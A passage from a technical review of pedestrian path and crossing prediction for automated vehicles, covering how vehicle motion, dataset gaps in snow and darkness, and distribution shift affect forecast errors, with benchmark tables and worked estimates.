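|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0 pixels/s | 100 pixels/s to the right |
| Walks left towards the car's path at 1.4 m/s | 70 pixels/s to the left | 30 pixels/s to the right |
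| Jogs left towards the car's path at 2 m/s | 100 pixels/s to the left | 0 pixels/s |

When the car is moving, a woman walking into the road can appear in the camera image to drift away from it. If a jogging woman will be directly in front of the camera in two seconds, when the car reaches her, her bounding box stays at the same horizontal position until then and only grows.

Turning has an even larger effect. When a car turns at 20 degrees a second, everything near the centre of the image shifts by about 350 pixels a second, five times the apparent speed of someone walking in front of a stationary car.

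A vehicle that measures its own movement and its distance from a pedestrian can convert the pedestrian's positions to fixed ground coordinates, as Zhang and Berger did with Waymo's lidar data. Models that work on images need another way to separate the pedestrian's movement from the vehicle's. *GTransPDM* (2024), which forecasts whether a pedestrian will cross, uses reference lines in the image to recover the pedestrian's sideways movement.

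### Rasouli's benchmark on PIE

*A Novel Benchmarking Paradigm and a Scale- and Motion-Aware Model* (Rasouli, 2023) was an early demonstration of how much the vehicle's own motion affects prediction. Rasouli divided the test data of the PIE dashcam dataset by pedestrian size, pedestrian movement and the car's speed, then tested how well five predictors forecast the next 1.5 seconds from half a second of observation.

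He scored them by the mean squared error of the box in pixels and by a scaled version that divides this error by the average box area. The two measures rank people at different distances in opposite order. For BiTraP, which receives only the boxes, the pixel error was 134 for people less than 50 pixels tall and 1,633 for those over 300 pixels, so the nearest people looked hardest to predict. The scaled errors were 0.220 and 0.029, so the most distant people looked hardest. A box around a person 1.7 metres tall typically covers about one square metre at that person's distance, so the square root of the scaled error is roughly the error in metres, about 0.47 for the distant group and 0.17 for the near one.

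The next table gives the errors by vehicle speed. PedFormer also takes the car's speed and turning rate as input. ENCORE, the predictor that Rasouli built in response to the benchmark, takes the car's position, acceleration and turning rate.

| Vehicle speed (km/h) | Test samples | BiTraP, pixel error | BiTraP, scaled | PedFormer, scaled | ENCORE, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19,700 | 269 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
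| 0–5 | 4,800 | 704 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.028 |
| 5–10 | 2,400 | 1,221 | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.034 |
| 10–20 | 4,000 | 1,018 | 0.167 | 0.077 | 0.069 |
| 20–30 | 3,500 | 597 | 0.175 | 0.080 | 0.064 |
| Above 30 | 1,800 | 386 | 0.190 | 0.111 | 0.071 |

BiTraP's scaled error rose tenfold, from 0.019 to 0.190. Because the errors are squared, this is roughly a threefold rise in distance, from 0.14 to 0.44 metres. Most of the increase comes from the scaling. The pixel error rose by only 43%, but the average box was seven times smaller above 30 km/h because the people in those samples were further away.

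The car's speed affects prediction error even among pedestrians who appear about the same size in the image. For pedestrians 100 to 150 pixels tall, BiTraP's scaled error was 0.022 when the car was stationary and 0.242 when it was moving faster than 30 km/h.

### What knowing the vehicle's motion achieves

Changes in movement during the forecast were among the hardest cases:

| Scaled error | BiTraP | PedFormer | ENCORE |
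|---|---|---|---|
| Car goes straight | 0.035 | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| Car turns | 0.361 | 0.147 | 0.109 |
| Car keeps its speed | 0.039 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| Car changes speed | 0.174 | 0.085 | 0.065 |
| Pedestrian walks throughout | 0.041 | 0.028 | 0.025 |
| Pedestrian walks, then stands | 0.059 | 0.030 | 0.026 |
| Pedestrian stands, then walks | 0.079 | 0.067 | 0.061 |

PedFormer's error was 59% lower than BiTraP's when the car turned, but only 15% lower when a standing person began to walk. ENCORE's error was 26% and 9% lower than PedFormer's in the same two cases. The car can measure its own turn, whereas half a second of observing a person standing still gives little sign of when they will start walking. Someone about to stop usually slows down first, which may be why stopping was easier to predict.

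Part of ENCORE's advantage may not carry over to an automated vehicle. The model also receives the car's future motion, on the assumption that the car has already planned it. In a recording, that future motion includes the driver's reaction to the pedestrian. If the driver braked because someone stepped out, the model's input contains a clue that the person will step out. A vehicle that needs the forecast to decide whether to brake doesn't have this information.

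*TrajMamba* (Peng, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) uses only the car's motion up to the moment of the forecast. The network first extends the pedestrian's bounding box at constant velocity and constant scaling, then predicts a correction. For one-second forecasts on PIE, its average displacement error (ADE) was 7.72 pixels, compared with 13.08 for PedFormer and 8.35 for SGNet. Only a small part of this improvement came from feeding the car's motion into the forecasting stage instead of merging it with the pedestrian's motion beforehand, as the same network with merging had an error of 7.91 pixels.

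When predicting 1.5 seconds ahead, TrajMamba had the lowest error of the compared models on PIE, but three earlier models did better on the JAAD dataset. Peng and colleagues suggest one likely reason is that JAAD has only labels such as "moving slow" and "decelerating" instead of measured speeds. They don't report errors by speed, so it is unknown whether the model removes the rise in error that Rasouli found.

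### Too few samples at close range and high speed

Rasouli's two-factor breakdown, by pedestrian size and vehicle speed, is the better guide to the effect of speed, but it runs out of data where a collision would be most imminent. These are the test samples for the nearest pedestrians:

| Pedestrian height in the image | 10–20 km/h | 20–30 km/h | Above 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150–200 pixels | 427 | 153 | 25 |
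| 200–300 pixels | 290 | 58 | 1 |
| Over 300 pixels | 33 | 0 | 0 |

BiTraP's scaled error for people 200 to 300 pixels tall is based on only one sample when the car is moving faster than 30 km/h, so its value of 0.022 is weak evidence that BiTraP predicts as well at that speed as in a stationary car. The larger groups also contain fewer independent cases than samples, because consecutive samples overlap by half.

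### Speed as a stand-in for other conditions

Comparing slow and fast driving also means comparing different roads. A stationary car is often at a red light with people crossing in front of it, while a car above 30 km/h is more likely to be on an open stretch, passing people on the pavement. The PIE samples are consistent with this. Among people who kept walking or kept standing, 61% were walking when the car was stationary and 19% when it drove faster than 30 km/h.

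Time of day is also linked to speed, since traffic moves faster when roads are empty. Darkness cannot explain Rasouli's result because PIE has no night clips. In a dataset with both day and night clips, however, a difference in speed could be mistaken for an effect of darkness, as could a different mix of main roads and side streets. If 20% of day samples and 40% of night samples came from driving above 30 km/h and the rest from a stationary car, BiTraP's average scaled error would be 64% higher at night even if darkness had no effect.

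Comparing samples at the same speed removes this difference, but it also removes part of the real effect of darkness if drivers slow down because it is dark.

The car's speed can reveal whether a pedestrian will cross. *Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction* (2024) took cases in which a person was going to cross and the car was slowing down, and replaced the car's speeds with those from cases of constant speed. The AUC of the crossing predictions fell by 12.8%. The models had partly learned that a slowing car means a pedestrian will cross, which reflects the driver's behaviour more than the pedestrian's.

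To separate the effect of camera motion from the other effects of vehicle speed, researchers could take pedestrian paths recorded in ground coordinates and calculate how they would look from cars travelling at different speeds. The pedestrians' movements, the road and the time of day would be the same in every version, so any difference in prediction error would come from the moving viewpoint.

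## Which conditions the public datasets contain

The PIE dataset had too few samples of pedestrians close to fast-moving cars for Rasouli's breakdown by vehicle speed. Samples recorded in snow or darkness are even scarcer in most public datasets. To compare errors between conditions, researchers need enough crossings in each condition and labels identifying the condition of each crossing.

The table lists eleven datasets that researchers use to forecast pedestrians' paths or crossings. The JAAD and PIE counts are the current ones on York University's project pages, *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD) Dataset* and *Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE) Dataset*. The size of TITAN comes from *WatchPed* (2022), a paper on predicting crossings with smartwatch sensors. The Shifts figures come from *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021), and the pedestrian counts for nuScenes and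 Waymo come from Kalatian and Farooq. A dash marks information missing from the works cited here.

| Dataset | Place | Hours | Pedestrians | Night | Rain | Snow | Roads | Condition labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAAD | Kremenchuk (Ukraine) and four other cities | 0.8 | 2,786 | 3 clips | yes | yes | mostly urban, 1 to 6 lanes | weather, day or night, road surface, lanes, crosswalk |
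| PIE | Toronto | over 6 | 1,842 | none | none | none | one-way streets to wide boulevards | crosswalks and signals only |
| TITAN | Tokyo | 10 | 8,592 | none | – | – | – | none for light or signals |
| IDD-PeD | a South Asian city | about 2 labelled, over 100 driven | over 5,000 | yes | – | – | main roads, narrow streets | day or night, road type, mid-block, signal |
| nuScenes | Boston, Singapore | 5.5 | 8,143 | 99 of 850 scenes | 165 of 850 scenes | – | busy urban streets | night, rain, map |
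| Waymo (perception) | San Francisco, Mountain View, Phoenix | 11 | 23,056 | yes | – | – | downtown and suburban | – |
| Argoverse 2 | six US cities | – | – | – | – | – | – | map |
| Shifts | Moscow (85% of scenes) and five other places | 1,667 | present, no count | 33% of scenes | 3% | 7% | – | season, precipitation, light, map |
| inD | Aachen | – | up to 2,100 at one intersection | – | – | – | intersections | – |
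| ETH/UCY | Zurich, Cyprus | – | – | – | – | – | campuses, pedestrian zones | – |
| NightSteps | six cities | 1.2, cut from 6.7 | 244 | all | – | – | crowded centres to small streets | none |

Several weather entries are unresolved because the descriptions are vague. Bokkasam and colleagues write that they recorded IDD-PeD in "various weather conditions", but their labels don't include weather. Kalatian and Farooq compare datasets with a single row for night, rain and snow together, so their "Yes" for nuScenes and Waymo doesn't show which of the three they found. They also write that nuScenes provides no weather information, although its annotators marked rainy scenes. The descriptions of PIE are clearer. Landry and Akhloufi write that all of it was filmed in clear weather, and Takken and You describe the weather as sunny or overcast.

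JAAD has the most detailed condition labels and one of the smallest samples, with 82,032 frames, or 46 minutes of video at 30 frames per second. Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos (2016), in *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD)*, write that they filmed "only a few clips" at night, sunset and sunrise. They list 287 clips from Kremenchuk, 55 from North York in Toronto, 6 from Hamburg, 5 from New York and 4 from Lviv. These add up to 357, although the dataset has 346 clips, but about 80% come from Kremenchuk with either total. The North York clips come from a different, higher-resolution camera. If most of the snowy clips are from either Kremenchuk or North York, a comparison of snow with clear weather is also partly a comparison of countries and cameras.

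### The same label can mean different things

The snow tag in Shifts records falling snow. Winter scenes make up 56% of the dataset, but only 7% have the snow tag. A dry January day with packed snow on the pavement falls under "no precipitation", so some of the clear-weather scenes are probably slippery. *JAAD behavior*, a guide to JAAD's original labels, lists the weather and, in a separate entry, whether snow or water covers the road. In nuScenes, a scene can have the rain label when no rain is falling.

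The definition of night also varies between datasets. Takken and You count footage as night from one hour after sunset, while Shifts has separate tags for twilight and for astronomical night, when the sun is more than 18 degrees below the horizon. Takken and You filmed in Amsterdam from 10:30 to 11:30 pm in mid-May, which is still astronomical twilight at that latitude. The difference matters little on a street lit by lamps, but it affects pooling night samples from several datasets.

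### How few mid-block crossings remain

Kalatian and Farooq searched four datasets for people crossing between intersections. In Waymo's, they started with every pedestrian whom the sensors had tracked and applied one filter after another:

| Filter | Pedestrians left |
|---|---|
| All tracked pedestrians | 23,056 |
| In front of the car at some point | 1,182 |
| Seen on both the left and the right of the car | 280 |
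| Walking | 211 |
| Moving at 45 to 135 degrees to the car's path | 117 |
| Car does not turn | 55 |

Only 0.24% remained. Most of the loss came at the start, because lidar also records people behind the car and on pavements far to the side.

The count of 55 could be too high or too low. None of the filters checks for a traffic light or a marked crosswalk, so some of the 55 may have crossed at an intersection. Similar filters left 20 people in the smaller Lyft dataset, but Kalatian and Farooq watched the videos and found that none of them crossed mid-block. They don't report a similar check of the final 55. The filters may also have missed real mid-block crossings, since they remove anyone who appears on only one side of the car in a 20-second scene.

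The PIE count uses hand-made labels instead of filters, so it is more reliable than the Waymo count. Of PIE's 1,842 pedestrians, 517 crossed, 47 of them mid-block without a signal. That 2.6% share is ten times Waymo's, but the PIE team labelled only people near the road, so crossings per hour are a fairer comparison. Waymo has 55 such crossings in 11 hours, or 5 an hour. PIE has about 8 an hour over its stated six hours, or 5.6 over the 8.4 hours that its frame count implies.

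Kalatian and Farooq suggest that Lyft's dataset contains no mid-block crossings because it is only 2.5 hours long. But at Waymo's estimated rate of about 5 an hour, it should contain about 12, and the chance of finding none would be about 4 in a million. Location is a likelier explanation, since Lyft recorded only in Palo Alto, a suburban city. Alternatively, Waymo's true rate may be well below 5 an hour. In nuScenes, filtering left 200 of 8,143 pedestrians, some of them in car parks and private driveways, and the researchers give no final count.

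### An estimate for snow, night and wide roads together

These rates allow a rough estimate of how many mid-block crossings a dataset would hold in snow, at night and on a multi-lane road. The estimate uses a rate of 5 crossings an hour, a 12% share at night, as in nuScenes, and a 7% share in falling snow, as in Shifts. No source gives the share on multi-lane roads, so the estimate assumes one third.

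| | 11 hours, as in Waymo | 1,667 hours, as in Shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-block crossings | 55 | 8,335 |
| × 0.12 at night | 6.6 | 1,000 |
| × 0.07 in snow | 0.46 | 70 |
| × 1/3 on multi-lane roads | 0.15 | 23 |

An 11-hour dataset would probably contain no such crossing. A dataset as long as Shifts would contain about 23, or 64 if 33% of its driving were at night, as in Shifts. At the lower rate, collecting the 277 crossings needed to detect a 5-centimetre difference in average error would take about 20,000 hours of ordinary driving.

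Multiplying the shares assumes that the conditions are independent, which they aren't. Winter nights are long, so snow and darkness coincide more often than the product implies, but fewer people are out on a snowy night. Even if the estimate were off by a factor of five in either direction, an 11-hour dataset would still contain fewer than one such crossing. The snow share is also far too high for Waymo's three cities, where snow is rare. More footage like PIE's would not help, because PIE contains no night or snow footage.

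Deliberately recording in these conditions would take much less driving. If a team drove only on multi-lane roads on snowy nights, and people there crossed mid-block at the same rate of 5 an hour, it would need about 55 hours to record 277 crossings.

### Why coverage is thin

Malinin and colleagues explain that most self-driving companies keep their vehicles to a few places and routes because operating in a new city is expensive. The weather in a company's dataset is therefore largely the weather of those places. Academic datasets are no broader. For example, PIE's videos cover six routes in Toronto, and although the city has snowy winters, none of the footage shows one.

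Data cleaning for the Shifts dataset also removed scenes in which an onboard system had failed or tracked objects moved impossibly, for instance by passing through each other. This is reasonable because such tracks are unreliable. But snow and fog make sensor errors more likely, so cleaning probably removes a larger share of bad-weather scenes than of clear ones. It would also remove the cases in which a predictor receives its worst input.

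JAAD contains footage of bad weather, but the example settings for its software load only a "high visibility" subset of the videos. Researchers who keep that setting may train and test without much of the bad weather. *RNN-based Pedestrian Crossing Prediction using Activity and Pose-related Features* (2020) lists rain, snow, moving wipers and windshield reflections among the things in JAAD that hinder training, and notes that filtering them out can help a network learn but leaves less data.

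Labelling is slow, so teams label only a small part of what they record. Kotseruba and colleagues kept 46 minutes, or 0.3%, of about 240 hours of driving for JAAD. Bokkasam and colleagues labelled 205,145 frames, about two hours of video, out of more than 100 hours. Their annotators drew 494,854 boxes around pedestrians. At an assumed ten seconds each, the boxes would have taken nearly 1,400 hours, not counting the time to label actions. Takken and You drove through central Amsterdam for an hour at night and got 17 usable pedestrians, six of whom crossed.

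Teams with so little labelling time use it on clips in which pedestrians and drivers interact, and they don't select for weather. Some teams also never publish their data. Takken and You mention one such dataset, FU-PIP, which reportedly has more night footage than JAAD, PIE or TITAN.

Motion datasets avoid most manual labelling because they publish the output of a vehicle's own tracking software, so they are much larger. Waymo's motion dataset has 574 hours, against 11 for its perception dataset. But motion datasets often don't record weather or time of day. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral et al., 2026), which uses the Waymo motion data, defines a scenario as the tracks of all road users, a map, and details of the task such as whose path to predict. This definition omits weather and time of day. A researcher with only these inputs can compare wide roads with narrow ones, because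 the map shows them, but can't compare snow with clear weather. If a release included the date, time and place of each scene, researchers could look up the weather in public archives and calculate the height of the sun.

All 600,000 scenes in Shifts are tagged for season, precipitation and light, which shows that tagging is feasible at scale. The percentage of scenes with each tag doesn't reflect ordinary driving, because the team deliberately chose more scenes in which its own motion predictor had made mistakes, and more from places where its cars seldom drove.

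### Snow for detection and snow for behaviour

Several teams have recorded driving in snow to test whether sensors can find objects. The *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* has 75 scenes with 56,000 camera images, 7,000 lidar sweeps and 62,851 pedestrian labels, each marking where one person is in one sweep. If every person stayed in view for 50 sweeps, the labels would cover about 1,260 people. The annotators sorted objects into ten classes, such as cars, pedestrians and buses, and the project's description mentions no labels for crossing, waiting or looking at traffic. Researchers can use such a dataset to measure how often a detector misses people in snow, but they can use it to study how people walk only if each person's labels are linked from sweep to sweep.

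Datasets that label what pedestrians do in snow are much harder to find, but JAAD is one. It labels snowy weather and snow-covered roads, and records when each person walks, stands, looks or crosses. Kotseruba and colleagues included bad weather on purpose, partly because hoods and umbrellas hide a pedestrian's face from the driver. PedAnalyze's *Environment Condition Tags*, a scheme for annotating pedestrian video, include one for snow, but this doesn't show that anyone has collected snowy footage with the scheme.

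JAAD is too small for measuring the effect of snow on forecasts. Only 686 of its 2,786 pedestrians have behaviour labels, and 495 of those cross. JAAD would supply 277 snowy crossings only if 56% of those 495 were in snow. It records positions in pixels and has no measured vehicle speeds, so calculating errors in metres requires further assumptions.

The labels may be less reliable in bad weather, or at least less suited to forecasting. *Pedestrian intention prediction in Adverse Weather Conditions with Spiking Neural Networks* (2024) tested networks on JAAD's bad-weather clips and traced the errors to particular videos. In one, a man walks across the car's path, but the network's forecast that he would cross counts as wrong under the dataset's label. In a small bad-weather subset, a few such clips can account for much of the apparent effect of weather.

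Shifts is the best existing source for pedestrian paths in falling snow, though it was built for forecasting vehicle motion. It has 41,821 ten-second snow scenes, 116 hours in total. They include pedestrians' positions and velocities five times a second, along with crosswalks, speed limits and traffic lights. Researchers could use the first five seconds of a pedestrian's track as input and score a forecast against the other five. The dataset has no labels for behaviour such as looking or hesitating. The paths come from the car's own sensors and tracker, so in heavy snow, an error in the recorded path would count as a forecast error.

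## What happens when a condition is missing from training

PIE contains no crossings in snow or at night. Training adjusts a network's weights to minimize the average error on the recorded examples, so if a network is trained only on PIE, the errors it would make in those conditions do not affect its weights.

Distribution shift can change what the predictor receives, how people respond, or both. Let $x$ stand for the predictor's inputs and $y$ for the path the person then takes:

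$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

If $p(x)$ changes, the predictor receives unfamiliar inputs, such as darker images or shorter tracks. If $p(y \mid x)$ changes, a familiar input leads to a different path. For example, a woman who faces a four-second gap in traffic may cross on dry asphalt but wait on ice, although her half-second track at the kerb looks the same in both cases. Better sensors can't correct the resulting prediction error. The virtual street experiment in Saarbrücken and Tokyo came close to isolating this kind of error, because a network trained on German participants made poor predictions for Japanese participants even without sensor errors.

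### Why a snow input cannot help

Giving the network an input that reports snow doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one unit of the network adds up its inputs, with $s = 1$ in snow and $s = 0$ otherwise:

$$h = w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_s s + b \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_s} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\cdot s$$

Training changes each weight in proportion to the derivative of the error $L$. If $s$ is zero in every example, the derivative for $w_s$ is always zero, and the weight keeps the random value it had before training. On the first snowy day, $h$ shifts by that random value. If $h$ were the forecast walking speed and $w_s$ were 0.2, the network would add 0.2 metres per second to everyone's forecast speed, or 0.4 metres to their forecast position after two seconds. Many training methods also shrink unused weights towards zero, in which case the network makes the same forecast as in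 clear weather.

A network can also make errors with an input that did vary in training, such as temperature. People in Toronto walked faster in the cold, but a network that extended this trend to a freezing day would predict fast walking on ice, where people slow down.

### Shifts: new weather in new cities

Malinin and colleagues included a test of distribution shift in their Shifts dataset. They trained predictors on 388,406 Moscow scenes without rain, sleet or snow, then tested them on dry Moscow scenes and on scenes in all types of weather from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor. The table gives the average displacement error over five seconds for the best of up to five forecasts.

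| Predictor | Dry Moscow | New cities, all weathers | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning, one network | 0.829 m | 1.084 m | 31% |
| Behavioural cloning, five networks | 0.777 m | 1.014 m | 31% |
| Deep imitative model, one network | 0.759 m | 0.942 m | 24% |
| Deep imitative model, five networks | 0.728 m | 0.918 m | 26% |

The final error rose by 31% to 40%. All these forecasts are for vehicles, and pedestrians appear only as part of the surroundings, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much worse pedestrian forecasts would become.

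These results also can't show how much of the increase comes from weather, because the city changes in every shifted scene. The published scene counts suggest that weather contributed less than the change of city. The whole evaluation set has 2,057 scenes with precipitation outside Moscow, so at most 21% of the 9,939 scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor can have any. If the dry scenes there were as easy as those in Moscow, the wet and snowy ones would need an average error of at least 1.65 metres, more than twice the Moscow error, to produce the 0.918 in the last row.

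The training scenes probably still included snow on the ground, because the snow tag that Malinin and colleagues used to remove scenes covers only falling snow.

A cleaner test would use the 62,098 Moscow scenes with precipitation that are in the training part of the dataset but left out of the standard split. Researchers could train a model on dry Moscow scenes, test it on snowy ones and score its predictions for pedestrians instead of vehicles. The city, sensors and map would stay the same, although snow could still coincide with different traffic or times of day.

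### Withheld road layouts

To create the shifts in ControlledShifts, Navarro and colleagues took about 45,000 scenes from Waymo's motion data, withheld 15% of them based on a property such as road layout, and trained on the rest. For road layout, they converted each map into a graph, grouped similar graphs, and withheld the groups that differed most clearly from the others. These turned out to be simple roads, mostly long straight corridors with few crossing points.

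The comparison covers four established predictors and a small baseline that receives only the ego-vehicle's past movement. The figures are averages over all five models, using the best of six forecasts.

| Withheld scenes | Change in final error | Change in collisions between forecast paths and other road users |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| Unusual road layouts | +13.0% | −5.4% |
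| Scenes with high safety relevance | +10.9% | +25.6% |
| Scenes with the most irrelevant road users, which the researchers then deleted | +21.1% | −21.9% |

The 13% average increase in error for road layouts includes the baseline, whose error fell by 5%. The errors of the other four predictors rose by between 8% and 37%, with an average of 17%. So a simpler road can still produce larger errors if the training data lacked it. But the forecasts are for the ego-vehicle, which has to follow the lanes. A pedestrian's path depends on the layout in other ways, such as where the median is, so the 13% doesn't apply to pedestrian prediction.

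Navarro and colleagues condense such results into two scores. Both start from the ratio of a reference error to the predictor's error, calculated once for familiar scenes and once for withheld ones:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{reference error}}{\text{predictor's error}} \qquad r = \text{mean over error measures of } \sqrt{\rho_{\text{familiar}}\;\rho_{\text{withheld}}}$$

The quality score compares a predictor's errors with those of the small baseline, and the stability score compares them with the errors of the same predictor trained and tested on a random split. In the road-layout test, for example, Wayformer, one of the four predictors, had a final error of 2.72 metres on familiar scenes and 2.93 on withheld ones, while the baseline's errors were 8.04 and 7.68. Dividing the baseline's errors by Wayformer's gives ratios of 2.96 and 2.62, and the square root of their product is 2.78. On a random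 split, Wayformer's errors were 2.31 and 2.33 metres, which gives ratios of 0.85 and 0.79 and a result of 0.82. Averaged over all five error measures, Wayformer's quality score is 2.02 and its stability score is 0.89.

A quality above 1 means the predictor did better than the baseline, and a stability below 1 means it did worse than on a random split. A weak predictor can be very stable because it has little accuracy to lose. The baseline had the highest stability for road layouts, 1.19, mainly because its errors were smaller on those test scenes than on a random selection. Stability therefore depends on both the effect of the missing condition and the difficulty of the test scenes. Navarro and colleagues trained each predictor only once per test, so some of the smaller differences may come from the random starting point.

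### Detecting an unfamiliar scene

If a vehicle could tell that a scene differs from its training data, it could at least treat the forecast with suspicion. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, presented a detector for this at the CVPR computer vision conference. It works in four steps:

1. Split the observed track into an earlier and a later half.
2. Using the finished predictor's internal description of the earlier half, forecast the later half with a small additional network. The future is unknown when the vehicle needs the score, but the later half has already happened.
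3. Compare this forecast with the recorded positions and calculate the error.
4. Calculate how strongly the numbers entering the additional network's last layer would have to change to reduce that error. The size of this gradient is the score, and a high score marks an unfamiliar scene.

The original predictor stays unchanged, and the calculation takes 3 to 4 milliseconds.

On the Shifts data, the detector reached an AUC of 71.0%, compared with 56.8% for the best earlier method. AUC is the chance that a scene from the new cities gets a higher score than a scene from dry Moscow. Using the forecasting error alone as the score gave an AUC of 51%, barely better than guessing, probably because familiar scenes can also be hard to forecast.

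An AUC of 71% is still too low for a reliable alarm. If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar scenes are normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of familiar scenes would catch about 19% of unfamiliar ones, compared with about 8% for the earlier method.

De Vita and colleagues also removed certain manoeuvres from the training data of Argoverse, another set of vehicle tracks, and tested whether the detector recognised them as unfamiliar. It reached 71.3% for right turns, 70.3% for left turns and 79.2% for high speeds. However, the results varied more between runs, and the unfamiliar scenes often had lower gradients than the familiar ones, the reverse of the pattern in Shifts. An engineer can't set a threshold without knowing in advance whether unfamiliar scenes will have higher or lower gradients.

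Detecting an unfamiliar condition would be harder with pedestrians. The detector used five seconds of observation on Shifts, while many pedestrian predictors receive half a second to two seconds. It also works from positions and a map, so it can't detect snow until the snow changes someone's track.

### Training on one pedestrian dataset and testing on another

Most tests on pedestrians concern predicting whether they will cross. Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors*, trained eleven predictors on one of two datasets, PIE or JAAD, and tested them on the other. All eleven did clearly worse on the other dataset, and some did worse than random guesses based on the share of people who cross. Standard video networks also performed about as well as networks designed to predict crossings, so a ranking on one dataset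 may not hold on another.

In *GLANCE-LT*, Vinkestijn and You (2026) trained predictors on PIE and tested them on both datasets, at one to four seconds before the event. TrEP and PVIM rely mainly on the pedestrian's bounding box and the car's speed. The last two columns show a vision-language model, which takes images and text, and whose instructions list cues to check, such as head direction and the traffic light. The figures are AUC scores, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

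| Time before the event | TrEP, PIE | TrEP, JAAD | PVIM, PIE | PVIM, JAAD | Vision-language, PIE | Vision-language, JAAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 2 s | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 3 s | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| 4 s | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.63 |

Vinkestijn and You suggest that the vision-language model transfers better because it uses signs of planning. Four seconds before the event, 73% of the people in PIE who later crossed had their heads turned to the road, compared with 37% of those who didn't. The difference in movement was much smaller, with 38% of those who crossed and 30% of those who didn't moving towards the road.

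The advantage at four seconds is uncertain because JAAD has only 59 samples that far ahead, about 20 of them crossings. The 95% confidence interval for the score of 0.63 runs from roughly 0.47 to 0.79. The fall in TrEP's score from 0.83 to 0.47 is too large to be due to chance.

Neither study isolates weather or light. JAAD and PIE differ in city, camera, the size at which pedestrians appear in the images, and the share of pedestrians who cross. In Gesnouin and colleagues' tests, 62% of pedestrians cross in the part of JAAD with behaviour labels, compared with 28% in PIE. The results show that crossing predictors can fail on a different dataset even without a change to snow or darkness.

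Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (*Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, 2026) trained the same trajectory predictor on each of 24 datasets and tested it on the other 23, for a total of 552 pairs. They also trained a network to describe each scene by 32 numbers, and measured how poorly the training dataset's distribution of these numbers covered the test dataset's. Errors tended to be larger where coverage was worse, with a rank correlation of 0.81. When datasets were compared by average speed alone, the correlation was 0.62.

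The measure depends on the direction of comparison. Waymo's motion data cover nuScenes about a hundred times better than nuScenes covers Waymo's data, so training on Waymo's broader set and testing on nuScenes should work better than the reverse. The datasets of pedestrians on campuses and shopping streets are far from nearly all the driving data, though uniD and View-of-Delft, which both include many pedestrians, are partial exceptions.

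All 552 pairs come from the same 24 datasets, so they aren't independent, and the correlation is less certain than its narrow confidence interval (0.78 to 0.84) suggests. The method also needs recordings from both the training conditions and the new ones, so it can't predict a model's accuracy on snowy nights until such nights have been recorded.

### What each remedy can repair

Distribution shift affects forecasts through people's behaviour and through the sensors, and few remedies address both.

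| Remedy | Repairs behaviour | Repairs sensing |
|---|---|---|
| Record the condition from a vehicle | yes | yes |
| Give rare cases more weight | only if the data contain them | only if the data contain them |
| Virtual reality | partly | no |
| Simulation | as far as the simulated people are realistic | as far as the simulated sensors are realistic |
| Generated snow or night images | no | partly |
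| Restoring bad images | no | partly |
| Wider uncertainty | no | no |

### Recording more

None of the studies covered here measures how much snowy or night-time recordings improve forecasts of pedestrian paths. The closest result is for detection, where training on snowy scans improved lidar detectors, partly because the sensors were better matched. Takken and You used their night clips only for testing, and note that it remains uncertain whether models trained on daytime data work at night.

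Pooling existing datasets brings large gains, though not necessarily because of the extra data. Gao, Luan and colleagues (2025) assembled 859 hours of human movement from 12 datasets and trained their model, OmniTraj, on ten of them. On the other two, its average displacement error was 70% and 74% lower than that of an earlier model also trained on pooled data. But the earlier model assumed a fixed frame rate, while OmniTraj receives the frame rate as an input. A model that assumes the wrong frame rate gets people's speeds wrong, so much of the gain may come from correcting that error. Adding more recordings of clear days would also leave a model's weight for snow at its random starting value.

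Adding the missing condition later can make a predictor worse in the original conditions. When Westny and colleagues trained a predictor further on a second dataset, it tended to become less accurate on the first, especially if the two were very different. The correlation between the datasets' difference and the loss of accuracy was 0.73, though from only 20 pairs. A predictor trained further on snowy recordings alone might therefore become less accurate on dry days, so the additional training should mix snowy and dry recordings.

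Domain adaptation needs less preparation of the new data. It trains a network on one dataset while making its internal descriptions of that dataset and a second one as similar as possible. Because similar descriptions lead to similar forecasts, this helps if snow only makes the tracks noisier, but it can do harm if people with similar tracks behave differently in snow. *Trajectory Prediction Method for person under WSN with Hierarchical Envelope Adversarial Domain* (2026) lists several domain adaptation methods for pedestrians but calls the research limited.

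### Giving rare cases more weight

A team can also make rare examples count for more in training. With three night clips among 347 in JAAD, each would need 115 times the weight of a day clip for night to make up half of the total. The formula for the effective number of examples shows the cost:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{688^2}{344 + 3 \times 114.7^2} \approx 12$$

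The 347 clips would carry about as much information as 12 equally weighted clips, and the network would probably memorise the three night streets. Weighting cannot help when the data contain no examples of a condition, as with night in PIE.

Rare events in familiar conditions are a better target for improving predictors than conditions missing from training. In *SafeShift*, Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2023) searched Waymo's motion data for scenes that would have become dangerous if a road user had carried on as before. They kept the most extreme scenes for testing, and their changes to the predictors cut the collision rate of the forecast paths by 10% on average. Avineri and colleagues' heavier penalty on large errors had a similar aim. Neither result involves weather or light.

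### Virtual reality and simulation

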